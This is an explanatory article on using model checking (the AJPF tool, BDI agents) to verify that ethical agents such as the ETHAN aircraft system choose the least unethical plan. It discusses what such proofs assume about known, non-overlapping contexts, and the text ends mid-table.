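# Model checking machine ethics when the context is not fixed and several plans are acceptable

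## Model checking and agents that choose among plans

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a formal model of a system has a stated property. A program called a model checker searches every possible run of the model, and if a run breaks the property, it returns that run as a counterexample. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field independently in the early 1980s, and hardware and software makers now use it widely. Machine ethics is the study of how computer systems can reason about right and wrong. In the 2010s, researchers began using model checking to prove that a program with several courses of action would pick the least unethical one. An early example was ETHAN, an agent that makes emergency decisions for an uncrewed aircraft.

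Those early proofs assumed that the designers knew in advance every context (a class of situations to which the same ethical settings apply), that only one context applied at a time, and that the agent could rank its plans from best to worst. Whether the method still works without these assumptions depends on what a model checker searches and how such an agent chooses among plans.

### The model, the property and the search

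A model checker takes a model, M, and a property, φ. The model describes the system as a finite set of states, lists the steps that can lead from one state to the next, and labels each state with the facts that are true there. A run is an endless path through these states, and φ is a formula about runs. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, pose the problem as whether M satisfies φ from a given starting state, usually written M ⊨ φ.

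Suppose φ states that nothing bad ever happens. The checker begins at the starting state, follows every step out of it, and records each new state it reaches, continuing from those states until it finds no more. Because M is finite, this search ends. If no recorded state is labelled "bad", the property holds on every run, however long. If one is, the path that led to it is the counterexample. For a property of the form "something good eventually happens", the checker instead looks for a loop that a run could repeat forever without reaching the good state.

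Testing tries only some runs and can miss one that violates φ, whereas a model checker covers them all. This can take a lot of time and memory because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combined states, and an n-bit counter alone has 2ⁿ. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main practical obstacle in the field. The standard remedy is abstraction, which leaves out of M whatever has no bearing on φ. Any proof about M therefore relies on the modeller having left out only details that don't affect φ.

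### "Always", "eventually", and which runs count

We can state properties of runs in temporal logic, which describes what holds at different times. Its two main operators are □ and ◇. □p, read "always p", is true if p holds now and at every later moment. ◇p, read "eventually p", is true if p holds now or at some later moment.

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, illustrates the method with a toy robot that has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is one. Its two Boolean inputs have only four possible combinations. In one of these, the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path, so both rules apply and the order in which it tries them determines what it does.

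| Obstacle | Path | Rules that fit | Action, stop rule first | Action, follow rule first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | neither | none | none |
| yes | no | stop | stop | stop |
| no | yes | follow | follow | follow |
| yes | yes | both | stop | follow |

The environment model is the part of the model that specifies which inputs the agent may receive. Here it allows any combination of inputs to follow any other, or to repeat. M then has four states, one for each row, and sixteen steps between them. There are infinitely many runs, but the checker needs to visit only four states.

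The property □(obstacle → stop) means that the robot stops whenever there is an obstacle. If the stop rule comes first, the property holds in all four states, so M satisfies it. If the follow rule comes first, the checker returns the fourth row as a counterexample. A tester who tried each input separately would have passed both versions.

Formulas can also differ in which runs they cover. If ◇follow has to hold in all runs, it means that the robot eventually follows a path in every run. This is false even for the well-ordered robot, because the environment might never offer a path. If the formula has to hold in only some run, it means that the robot can eventually follow a path, which is true. Clarke and colleagues write the first reading as AF (along all futures) and the second as EF (along some future). Linear temporal logic, which most agent checkers use, has only the first reading. In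 simple cases, one can still show that some run reaches p by asking the checker to prove that p never happens. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a run that reaches p.

Adding a hypothesis about the world can also repair the failed property. The repaired property is that, on every run of the well-ordered robot, if a path without an obstacle eventually appears, then the robot eventually follows a path. The hypothesis is now explicit, so readers can judge whether it is plausible.

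### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

The agents in this literature are mostly BDI agents, programs that choose what to do from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. A belief is just an entry in a store of logical facts that the rest of the program can look up.

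What the agent does with its beliefs and goals depends on its plans, which a programmer normally writes beforehand. A plan has three parts:

- the *trigger*, the event that brings the plan up for consideration, typically a new goal or a new belief;
- the *guard*, a condition that must be true before the agent may use the plan;
- the *body*, the sequence of actions, new goals and changes of belief that the agent then carries out.

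In the notation of Gwendolen, one of the BDI programming languages, the toy robot might look like this, with `+!travel` marking the arrival of the goal to travel and `B` standing for "the agent believes":

```
+!travel : { B obstacle } <- stop;
+!travel : { B path }     <- follow_path;
```

When the goal arrives, the interpreter finds the plans in its library whose trigger matches and tests each plan's guard against the agent's current state. The plans that pass are the applicable plans. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains that if there are several, AgentSpeak, the language from which Gwendolen and many others descend, simply selects one. According to Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, the toolkit in which the Gwendolen interpreter is written has a selection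 function that treats the applicable plans as a list and takes the first by default. The designer of a language or an application can override this function.

The order of lines in a file can therefore determine the fourth row of the table. That may be harmless for a robot in a corridor, but when the applicable plans are different places to crash-land, the choice needs a better basis. Ethical reasoning can provide one, as in ETHAN, which compares its plans by the ethical concerns that each would violate.

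Guards may also require that the agent does *not* believe something. The languages handle this with the closed-world assumption, under which an agent does not believe anything it cannot derive from its beliefs and rules. Dennis and colleagues use the assumption in a robot that searches a grid for a survivor. One rule lets the robot conclude that the area is empty if there is no square it does not believe is empty. The robot needs no separate fact to mark a square as unchecked, because the missing belief already marks it.

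Guards that test for the absence of a belief are convenient but easy to misuse. "The agent does not believe that there are people in the field" and "the agent believes that there are no people in the field" are different conditions. The toolkit distinguishes them, but the programmer has to choose the right one. The first condition holds when the field is empty, but also when the field is crowded and the camera has failed. The same problem arises with any circumstance that the designers gave the agent no way to represent. The agent can't form a belief about it, so every guard that tests only for the absence of such a belief allows the plan.

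### Checking the program itself

Most of the work on verified machine ethics discussed here uses the tool AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). AJPF is part of the Model Checking Agent Programming Languages (MCAPL) framework, whose other main part is the Agent Infrastructure Layer toolkit. The Autonomy and Verification project publishes the framework with interpreters for Gwendolen and several other languages.

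Most model checkers need someone to write a model of the program first, so the proof is only as reliable as the model is accurate. AJPF runs the agent's own code instead. It builds on Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine that records every point where execution could have gone another way, returns to it, and tries the alternative. This slows checking down. AJPF's developers described the system as relatively slow in 2011, and *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) still calls it particularly slow.

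To the temporal operators AJPF adds five more, four about the agent and one about its surroundings. For an agent *a* and a fact or action *f*:

- **B**ₐ *f* is true if *f* follows from *a*'s beliefs;
- **G**ₐ *f* is true if *f* is among *a*'s goals;
- **I**ₐ *f* is true if *f* is a goal of *a* and *a* has selected a plan for it;
- **A**ₐ *f* is true if the last action to change the environment was *f*, and *a* took it;
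- **P** *f* is true if *f* holds in the simulated environment outside the agent.

The formula □(**B** obstacle → ◇**A** stop) means that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it eventually takes the action of stopping. The checker tests the formula on all runs, while an environment model feeds the agent every combination of inputs. In the search-and-rescue example, the only input that varies is whether the robot sees a human each time it consults its sensors, and AJPF explores both possibilities. Dennis and colleagues proved in this way that if the robot believes it can leave the area, then it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. They also proved, for a three-by-three grid, that a robot that never believes it sees a human eventually believes it has visited every square.

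Neither result proves that the robot will find anybody. To prove that, the team had to assume that the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the human stays put. They then used a separate theorem prover to derive from these assumptions and the second result that the robot eventually finds the human. The proof fails if the human may move around, because the robot and the human could keep missing each other.

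The restriction to beliefs is deliberate. A conventional safety proof would establish □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, whereas this approach establishes □**B**¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for this in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. First, nobody can build an exact model of the real world, so a proof about real outcomes would rest on approximations hidden in the model. Second, people judge one another similarly, and consider someone to have behaved safely if they took all the available information into account and competently made the safest choice, even if things then went wrong. The approach usefully separates an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous option from one that does so unknowingly, but its guarantee is limited, because a robot whose camera cannot see can still satisfy every property of this kind.

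### Why anyone would verify ethics

Many machines have ethics built into them but do no reasoning. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor calls these implicit ethical agents. His examples are cockpit alarms that warn of nearby ground and cash machines that must pay out the right amount. Their designers settled the ethical questions, and the machine's response is fixed. An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules of conduct and applies them to its situation. Moor's scheme has two further classes, at the extremes. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, while full ethical agents have consciousness and free will, as adult humans do. Moor allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only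 in degree.

The toy robot that stops for obstacles is an implicit agent, which ordinary safety engineering can deal with, but explicit agents are harder. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that explicit agents are needed when designers can no longer work out in advance the ethics of every course of action a system might face. Such a system still cannot be held responsible for its actions, so whoever develops or deploys it has a duty to make sure it reasons ethically.

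There is also a more practical motive, because an uncrewed aircraft needs regulatory approval before it can fly in civil airspace. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and points out that the body may need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit on record has a different fault from one that speeds because it has concluded that only speeding will prevent a crash. When a system's beliefs and intentions are explicit, this difference is visible and can be checked using formulas with **B** and **I**. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues had already checked a model of an aircraft's control system against a selection of the British Rules of the Air, in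 *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. A later study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft*, gave 23 properties drawn from those rules and from notions of good airmanship.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem of assuring autonomous systems as unresolved. It also describes a trade-off between symbolic agents, which are often easier to inspect and verify, and machine-learned components, which typically scale better. Proofs with AJPF concern the symbolic part. If a robot uses a neural network to recognise people and a BDI agent to decide what to do, the proofs cover only the agent's decisions.

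### Verification and validation

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between verification ("Am I building the product right?") and validation ("Am I building the right product?"). Model checking is a method of verification. It can prove that the toy robot stops whenever it believes there is an obstacle, but whether a robot should stop when it meets an obstacle halfway across a railway line is a question for validation.

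In machine ethics the second question is unusually hard, because people disagree about the right answer to many dilemmas. One response is to have the people affected by a system inspect and approve its ethical encoding (the rules, utilities or rankings from which it reasons). Dennis and Fisher reject the claim that this would make the system correct by construction and leave nothing to verify, and they cite one of their own bugs as evidence.

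They had worked on a smart home that reasoned by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology which, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The encoding gave people's safety a utility of +10 and having the lights on a utility of −1, for the electricity. In the model, a fire broke out at night, and people needed the lights on to see their way out. Because the lights had negative utility, they counted as a bad consequence used as a means to a good one, so the principle ruled them out and the house would not evacuate people.

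The reasoner had applied the principle exactly as written, so a proof that the program followed its theory would have succeeded. Dennis and Fisher therefore want to check two kinds of property. The first is whether the program implements its ethical theory. The second, which is closer to validation, is whether it gives the right answer, by day and by night, in particular scenarios where that answer is clear, such as a fire. Checking the second kind can expose a bad encoding but does not supply a better one, and the team that built the house could not agree on how to repair the encoding. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, which would remove the cost from the chain that leads to the door.

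## Proving that an agent picks the least unethical plan

To prove that a program implements an ethical theory, researchers must first write the theory as a procedure. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues did this for ETHAN, the emergency agent for uncrewed aircraft, by ranking the outcomes it should avoid. They used AJPF to prove that the agent risks a given harm only when every plan it has not yet tried is as bad or worse. They extended the work in 2016.

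### When the ordinary plans run out

On a normal flight, ETHAN follows plans that a programmer wrote beforehand. These plans are presumed ethical because earlier proofs showed that they follow the Rules of the Air. ETHAN reasons about ethics only if it has no applicable plan for its goal, or if it has tried one and the goal is still unmet. The aircraft may then need AI planning or learning to find a new plan, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) points out that such techniques are inherently hard to verify. The proof therefore excludes these techniques and covers only the agent's choice among the plans they produce.

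ETHAN extends the Gwendolen language and changes the interpreter's cycle in four ways:

- The agent stores a list of ethical concerns, each with a rank and a guard that states the context in which it applies.
- The agent records which plans it has tried for the current goal and does not try the same one twice.
- When no untried plan is left, the agent sends its goal and the relevant concerns to an external planner, which returns new plans and labels each with the concerns it might violate.
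- The agent picks the most ethical applicable plan, not the first in the list.

The planner receives the concerns but not their ranks. The team considered sending it the ranking and letting it return only the best plan, but decided against this because an operator may not want to reveal the ranking to an outside system. Withholding the ranks also keeps the comparison of plans inside the program that AJPF can check.

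Ronald Arkin's group had earlier used an ethical governor, a component that vetoes a military robot's unethical actions. A veto does not help an aircraft that has only bad options left. Dennis and colleagues therefore treat ethical concerns as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when it has no better option.

A concern such as "do not harm people" is too abstract for this purpose, because a movement of ten metres to the left may injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is high in the air. ETHAN therefore stores concrete concerns for each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, on the assumption that the designers know all the phases and that the aircraft is in only one at a time.

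### The order on plans

Each concern has a rank, a whole number from 1 upwards, and a higher rank means that violating the concern is worse. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ would violate. Then p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if at least one of these conditions holds:

- S₂ contains a concern that outranks every concern in S₁.
- At some rank *i*, S₁ contains fewer concerns than S₂, and each concern in S₁ that ranks above *i* pairs off with one of the same rank in S₂.

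If neither condition separates the two plans, they count as equally ethical.

The 2013 paper prints the condition about outranking with S₂ in both places. Read literally, it requires a concern in S₂ to outrank everything in S₂, including itself, which is impossible. One S₂ is almost certainly a misprint for S₁. In later lecture slides, Dennis restated the order in plain words. One plan is worse than another if it violates a concern and the other violates none, or if the worst concern that it alone violates is more serious than the worst that the other alone violates. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) repeats this wording, which fits the corrected condition.

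In the slides, when two plans' worst violations are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse. This differs slightly from the 2013 definition. Suppose plans A and B each violate a different concern of rank 3. Plan A also violates one concern of rank 2, while plan B also violates two of rank 1. Under the 2013 definition, A is worse because of its rank 2 violation, but under the slides' rule, B is worse because it has three violations and A has two. The two versions agree on all the aircraft scenarios in the 2013 paper.

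The 2013 order ranks plans by their gravest violations first and uses lesser ones only to break ties, so no number of lesser violations can outweigh a single graver one.

One scenario illustrates both conditions. The aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site, so the agent consults the external planner, which returns three plans.

| Plan | Concerns it would violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
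| Land in a field with overhead power lines | damage to critical infrastructure; collision with objects on the ground; the 500-foot low-flying rule; damage to the aircraft itself | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Land in a field with people in it | collision with people; the 500-foot rule | 5, 2 |
| Land on an empty public road | damage to critical infrastructure; the 500-foot rule | 4, 2 |

Landing in the field with people is the worst of the three plans because it violates a concern of rank 5, higher than any the other two violate. The power-line and road plans are equal at rank 4, but only the power-line plan has a violation at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

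Adding up the ranks and choosing the lowest total would also have selected the road, with a total of 6. If the road were unavailable, however, this method would select the field with people (7) over the power lines (10), whereas ETHAN's dictionary-like order would send the aircraft towards the power lines. ETHAN's order is safer for people in this case, but it reflects only whether a plan risks hitting people, not how many people are in the field.

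Dennis and Fisher reproduce the more formal definition from the 2016 article, in which an ethical ranking is a total order on a finite set of concerns, and two concerns may rank equally. Every ranking also includes an empty concern that nothing can violate. Violating any real concern is strictly worse than the empty concern, so a plan with no violations always ranks above a plan that has one.

### What the model checker proved

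The team developed its scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force fast-jet navigator and a private pilot. The one they model checked in 2013 begins with another aircraft approaching head-on. The Rules of the Air tell the agent to turn right, and it does, but the other aircraft stays on a collision course. The agent has now used up its ordinary plans and consults the planner. Four concerns are relevant:

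- φ₁, the rule to turn right (rank 2);
- φ₂, the 500-foot rule (rank 2);
- φ₃, not colliding with objects on the ground (rank 3);
- φ₄, not colliding with aircraft (rank 4).

The planner proposes three plans. Turning left violates φ₁, making an emergency landing violates φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, and returning to base violates φ₄. The agent turns left. The intruder matches the turn, so the agent returns to base.

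For the proof, the team let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan might succeed or fail. AJPF's property language had no operator for ethics. The team therefore made the interpreter record, as beliefs of the agent, which plans are applicable, which ones it has tried, and which concerns each plan violates. They also defined a belief, others_violate(L), which holds if every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L. AJPF then proved four properties:

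- □(**B** concern(φ₁) → **B** others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
- □(**B** concern(φ₂) → **B** others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
- □(**B** concern(φ₃) → **B** others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))
- □(**B** concern(φ₄) → **B** others_violate([φ₄]))

Here concern(φ) means that the agent's current plan violates φ. Together, the properties mean that if the agent's plan violates a concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates a concern at least as serious. On a desktop computer, each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and explored 54 states. Dennis and colleagues called the work preliminary and left open how it would scale. They also disliked having to add beliefs to the program just for the proof, since these can affect how the program runs.

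These four properties are weaker than the full order on plans. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent wrongly prefers the emergency landing to returning to base. The landing violates everything that the return does and two further concerns, so it is the worse plan. All four properties would still hold, because the untried return violates φ₄, which appears in every list. The properties rule out a grave violation when the agent could have committed only lesser ones, but they do not rule out unnecessary additional violations. The 2013 paper notes that similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

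Dennis lists three ways in which the team varied the model. In the intruder scenario, only whether the plans succeeded varied. Later checks went further in two ways. In one, the plans and their consequences were fixed, but which plans were available varied. In the other, the plans had no names or fixed consequences, and AJPF tried every combination of violated concerns to check that the aircraft always made the least unethical choice.

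The check that varied which landing sites were available used the fuel emergency, with an empty field as a fourth possible site. Dennis and Fisher report that, for any combination of available sites, the aircraft landed on a public road only if no empty field was available. This also tests the ranking, since a wrongly ordered ranking could send the aircraft to a site that its designers would reject.

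The overall result in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs". *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, cites this result as showing that formal verification can establish that an agent makes such a choice under a specified ranking.

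### A robot governor

ETHAN was a hypothetical aircraft programmed in a language made for the purpose. The same group applied the method to a design that already ran on physical robots. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory had built a consequence engine, a component that simulates each action open to a robot and picks one according to the predicted harm. In their experiments, a small robot tried to stop other robots, which stood in for humans, from falling into a hole. It succeeded every time with one "human", but with two it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

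Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that AJPF could check it. Their version first selects the actions with the least severe outcomes for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the least severe outcomes for the robot. To test the engine apart from any particular environment, they gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. This gives 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 65,536 combinations for all four. They used AJPF to prove that if the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole, every other action is predicted to do the same. They also proved that if the selected action puts the robot in the hole, each alternative either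 does the same or harms the human.

Even with such a proof, an agent's choices can lead to bad results. Dennis and colleagues also placed the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with two humans and a hole in the middle. One human never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, which put the hole between it and the second human. They note that the engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it cannot account for a harmless move now that may leave it with only harmful ones later.

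In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied the method to a governor that controlled a humanoid robot. They used Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, not because they thought these a good code of ethics, but because the laws are simple and well known. The governor simulates the available tasks, such as walking to a particular place, and compares them in the order of the laws:

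1. how far the task keeps the human from danger;
2. how close it brings the robot to the place where the human ordered it to go;
3. how far it keeps the robot from danger.

A later law counts only if the tasks tie on the earlier ones. Two tasks tie on a law if both are good enough, for example if both keep the human at least a set distance from danger. Two further rules settle any remaining ties by comparing waiting times or walking distances.

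Unlike the earlier engine, the governor can request new tasks. If all the tasks from the robot's ordinary controller would let the human come too close to danger, a planner adds three points at which the robot could move into the human's path. In one trial, a second robot played a human walking towards a dangerous object. The governor compared five destinations, found only two that would keep the "human" far enough away, and chose the one that was safer for its own robot. That robot intercepted the "human" and then went on to its goal.

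For the proof, the team removed the simulator and let AJPF supply its possible verdicts. For each pair of tasks and each law, the verdict could be that one task was better, that the other was, or that they were level. The properties correspond to the three laws:

- If the robot takes a task, no alternative does significantly better at keeping the human from danger.
- If an alternative would obey the human's order better, then the alternative puts the human in more danger.
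- If an alternative would be safer for the robot, then the alternative is worse for the human or for obedience.

AJPF proved each property in under a minute with two tasks, across 1,192 states, but the team stopped the search after a week with three. The three laws allow 27 combinations of verdicts for one pair of tasks. Three tasks make three pairs, which allow 19,683 combinations even before counting the tie-breaking rules.

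Some of the combinations of verdicts that AJPF could supply were cyclic, with task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. The governor then found no best task and selected none, so the property that it eventually selects a task failed. Bremner and colleagues excluded such cycles by assuming that the preferences are transitive (if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third). The assumption is reasonable when the preferences come from measured distances, and the team gave informal proofs that it holds. The three-task proofs then succeeded, though each took between 64 and 77 hours and covered about 1.7 million states.

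The proofs cover only up to three tasks, whereas the robot in the trial chose among five. The team argues that three are enough because its planner adds three at a time. The result probably extends to five, since the governor compares tasks in pairs, but AJPF did not check that case. The proofs also apply to a model that a translator built from the robot's Python code, not to the code itself.

Dennis and Fisher say this work verified that the governor followed the preferences they had given it, but "did not validate" whether those preferences matched the values of the people affected. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) reviews the 2015 proof and proposes Petri nets, a graphical mathematical notation for processes, for both verifying and validating models of ethical decisions.

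### What the proof takes as given

People supply the ranking that ETHAN's agent uses to choose its actions. As with the smart home's utilities, a proof that the agent follows the ranking can hold even if the ranking is wrong. The 2013 paper accidentally illustrates this with a scenario in which an uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The aircraft can turn left and hit the runway lights, turn right and risk hitting a member of staff, or continue towards a crewed aircraft. In the text, the crewed aircraft has the highest rank, 4, damage to the uncrewed aircraft has the lowest, 1, and the agent turns left. The program listing reverses these ranks. With the reversed ranks, the agent would continue towards the crewed aircraft, and the paper's definition would still count that as the "most ethical" plan.

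The labels on the plans also come from outside the agent. If, in the fuel emergency, the planner does not detect the people in the field, it labels the plan to land there only with the 500-foot rule. That plan's worst violation then has rank 2, compared with rank 4 for the road, so the agent lands among the people. Every property proved with AJPF still holds, because these properties are all about the agent's beliefs.

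In the aircraft scenarios, the team wrote stand-ins to supply the labels and plans instead of using a real planner. These returned a fixed list for each scenario, so the proof shows that the agent picks the least unethical plan on the list, but not that the list contains the best plan available to the aircraft. The planner in the 2019 robot did generate its own options, but it used a simple rule designed for that experiment, and Bremner and colleagues concede that those options are unlikely to be the best possible.

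The agent must also recognise that it needs a new list. In the brake-failure program, it believes all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed completely. If the sensor misses the failure, the ordinary take-off plan remains applicable, and the agent never consults the planner or its ethical ranking.

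## What it means to assume one context known in advance

For ETHAN, each phase of flight is a context with its own list of ethical concerns, and the agent uses the list for the phase it believes it is in. The proofs hold only if the designers have listed every context and the aircraft is never in two at once.

### Contexts, situations and guards

A context is a class of situations, and a situation is a particular time, place and set of circumstances in which an agent must choose. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues draw this distinction in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* and add that a situation can belong to several contexts. For example, a fire in the smart home at eleven at night belongs to both "night", when the residents normally don't need to see, and "fire", when they need to see to find the door.

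A context is how things are, whereas a guard is a test in the agent's program that checks what the agent believes. If the smoke detector has a flat battery, the house can be on fire while the guard "the agent believes there is a fire" is false. Writers on agents don't always separate the two. In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues use "context" for the conditions under which a plan is applicable, which this literature on verification calls the plan's guard.

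A context also differs from the environment model. The toy robot's environment model allows every combination of obstacle and path, so it would be the same in a warehouse and a hospital, even though the hospital might call for different ethical settings. A context affects the check only if someone has represented it in the model.

### From "do not harm people" to a list for each phase

People usually state ethical concerns in the abstract. "Do not harm people", for example, applies on a runway, in a hospital and at sea. Dennis and colleagues call these *formal* concerns, a term from moral philosophy. Their 2013 paper proposes four, for civilian flying only. They forbid damaging property, damaging the aircraft itself, harming animals and harming people, in order from least to most serious to violate.

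A formal concern has to be made specific to each context before a program can use it to rule out movements, because moving ten metres to the left may be dangerous on a taxiway and harmless at cruising height. Someone has to specify which observable outcomes would count as harming people in each context. These more specific concerns are called *substantive* concerns, and ETHAN stores each one as E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ is the outcome to avoid and i is its rank.

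Dennis and colleagues assumed that the designers knew every context, so they wrote the substantive concerns directly into the program and left out their links to the formal ones. This was simpler, but it left the program with no general concern from which to work out new specific ones. For example, ETHAN has a rule against colliding with people while lining up on the runway, but no general rule against harming people.

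Even with the links in place, the program could not have derived the substantive rankings automatically. The paper describes a substantive ranking as a refinement of the formal one, yet the two can disagree. The formal ranking treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but in the fuel emergency damage to the aircraft ranks lowest, at 1, and damage to critical infrastructure ranks 4. That may well be the better order for an aircraft with nobody on board. Other concerns, such as the rule to turn right, have no obvious counterpart among the four formal ones. Somebody therefore has to draw up and defend a separate ranking for each context.

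Dennis and colleagues said they assumed a single context at a time and a designer who knows all the contexts. The "unforeseen circumstances" in their title are only cases in which the agent has no ordinary plan that works. For example, no ordinary plan deals with a brake failure on the runway, but the designers had foreseen that the aircraft would line up there and had ranked the concerns for that phase.

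The program itself keeps the agent in a single context. In the abridged listing for the intruder scenario, when the sensors detect an aircraft head-on, a plan replaces the belief that the agent's own aircraft is cruising with the belief that it is in emergency avoidance. The plan's guard requires the agent to believe that it is cruising. If the intruder appears during another phase, such as an emergency landing, the plan does not apply, and nothing else in the listing starts the avoidance.

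### From the proof to a real flight

Anyone who relies on ETHAN's proof for a real flight needs an argument with four premises:

1. The property holds in every run of the model.
2. The model covers every context that the aircraft will meet.
3. In each of these contexts, exactly one ranking applies.
4. The labels on the plans are true, so that each label includes every concern that the plan would violate.

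If all four are true, then whenever the aircraft violates a concern, every plan it had not yet tried would have violated a concern at least as serious. AJPF establishes only that the property holds in every run of the model. The other premises are about the world, and any of them can be false even if the proof is correct.

An unforeseen context violates the assumption that the model covers every context. Suppose the aircraft runs low on fuel during a flood, and the only empty road is a town's evacuation route. Nobody gave the agent the concern "do not block an evacuation", so it lands on the road as it did in the original scenario.

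More careful designers would foresee more contexts, but Oren and colleagues argue that a designer can hardly foresee every situation in which an agent might consider a plan. In their example, a plan for building a refugee camp may take the terrain into account but assume that fuel is freely available. The norms that apply to the agent may also change over time or emerge from its dealings with other agents.

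The premise about labels fails when the planner or the agent misperceives the situation. The planner may overlook people in a field, or the agent may mistake its context. ETHAN sends the planner the concerns relevant to the current phase. If a faulty altimeter makes the agent believe it is still cruising when it is close to the ground, the planner receives the wrong list of concerns. It may then return "ten metres to the left" without mentioning people.

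Accurate sensors do not guarantee true labels, because a label is a prediction. In *Agents, Actions and Goals in Dynamic Environments*, Novák and Jamroga study how likely an agent's actions are to have the expected effects given in their descriptions. They call an environment ideal for an agent if every action always has its expected effect. They suggest that a controlled indoor space is usually ideal for a mobile robot, whereas snow, ice and gravel are not. Even if each action has its expected effect 95% of the time, whatever happened before, a plan of ten actions goes entirely as expected only about 60% of the time.

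Fisher and colleagues accept this limit and do not count their search-and-rescue robot as incorrect if its sensors miss a survivor buried under rubble. They treat the accuracy of a system's beliefs as a separate question, which their method does not address.

Designers can protect the premise about contexts by restricting the system to a permitted set of conditions, which engineers call an operational design domain. Farrell and colleagues observe that many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within such limits, and they consider the limits often deliberate and appropriate. The designers don't have to predict every context the system could meet, as long as the operator keeps it within the permitted ones.

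Assuming one context known in advance works better for a warehouse robot than for an aircraft. An operator can refuse to launch into a storm but cannot stop one from developing during the flight, and ETHAN's ethical reasoning starts only when the ordinary plans have failed. Farrell and colleagues also warn that unforeseen scenarios can invalidate earlier verification results. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that traditional assurance often separates work done during development from work done at runtime, and that the resulting arguments cannot adapt when the system or its surroundings change.

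### When two contexts overlap

If the aircraft is in two contexts at once, the premise that exactly one ranking applies is false. Dennis and colleagues give a small example in which contexts c₁ and c₂ both apply. Context c₁ gives the concern φ₁ rank 1 and φ₂ rank 2, while c₂ gives φ₁ rank 1 and φ₃ rank 2.

Write a ≼ b for "violating a is no worse than violating b". From c₁ we get φ₁ ≼ φ₂, and from c₂ we get φ₁ ≼ φ₃. Neither context tells us whether φ₂ ≼ φ₃ or φ₃ ≼ φ₂. The combined relation is a *preorder*, which means that it meets two conditions:

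- it is reflexive, so a ≼ a for every concern a;
- it is transitive, so if a ≼ b and b ≼ c, then a ≼ c.

ETHAN's original rankings also meet these conditions, but they compare every pair of concerns. A preorder may leave some pairs incomparable, as this one does with φ₂ and φ₃.

The gap matters only for some choices. A plan that violates only φ₁ is still better than one that violates only φ₂ or only φ₃. But if the agent has just two plans left, one violating φ₂ and the other φ₃, it has no basis for calling either more ethical.

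A rank only gives a concern's position within its own list, so φ₂ and φ₃ are not tied just because both have rank 2. A program that merged the two lists would wrongly count them as equally bad. For example, colliding with people has rank 3 in the runway scenario and rank 5 in the fuel emergency, but this does not mean that hitting someone is worse when fuel is low.

ETHAN's own scenarios show what merging could do. If the aircraft is low on fuel when it meets a crewed intruder, the lists for the fuel emergency and collision avoidance both apply.

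| Concern | Rank in the fuel emergency | Rank in collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with people on the ground | 5 | not listed |
| Collision with an aircraft | not listed | 4 |
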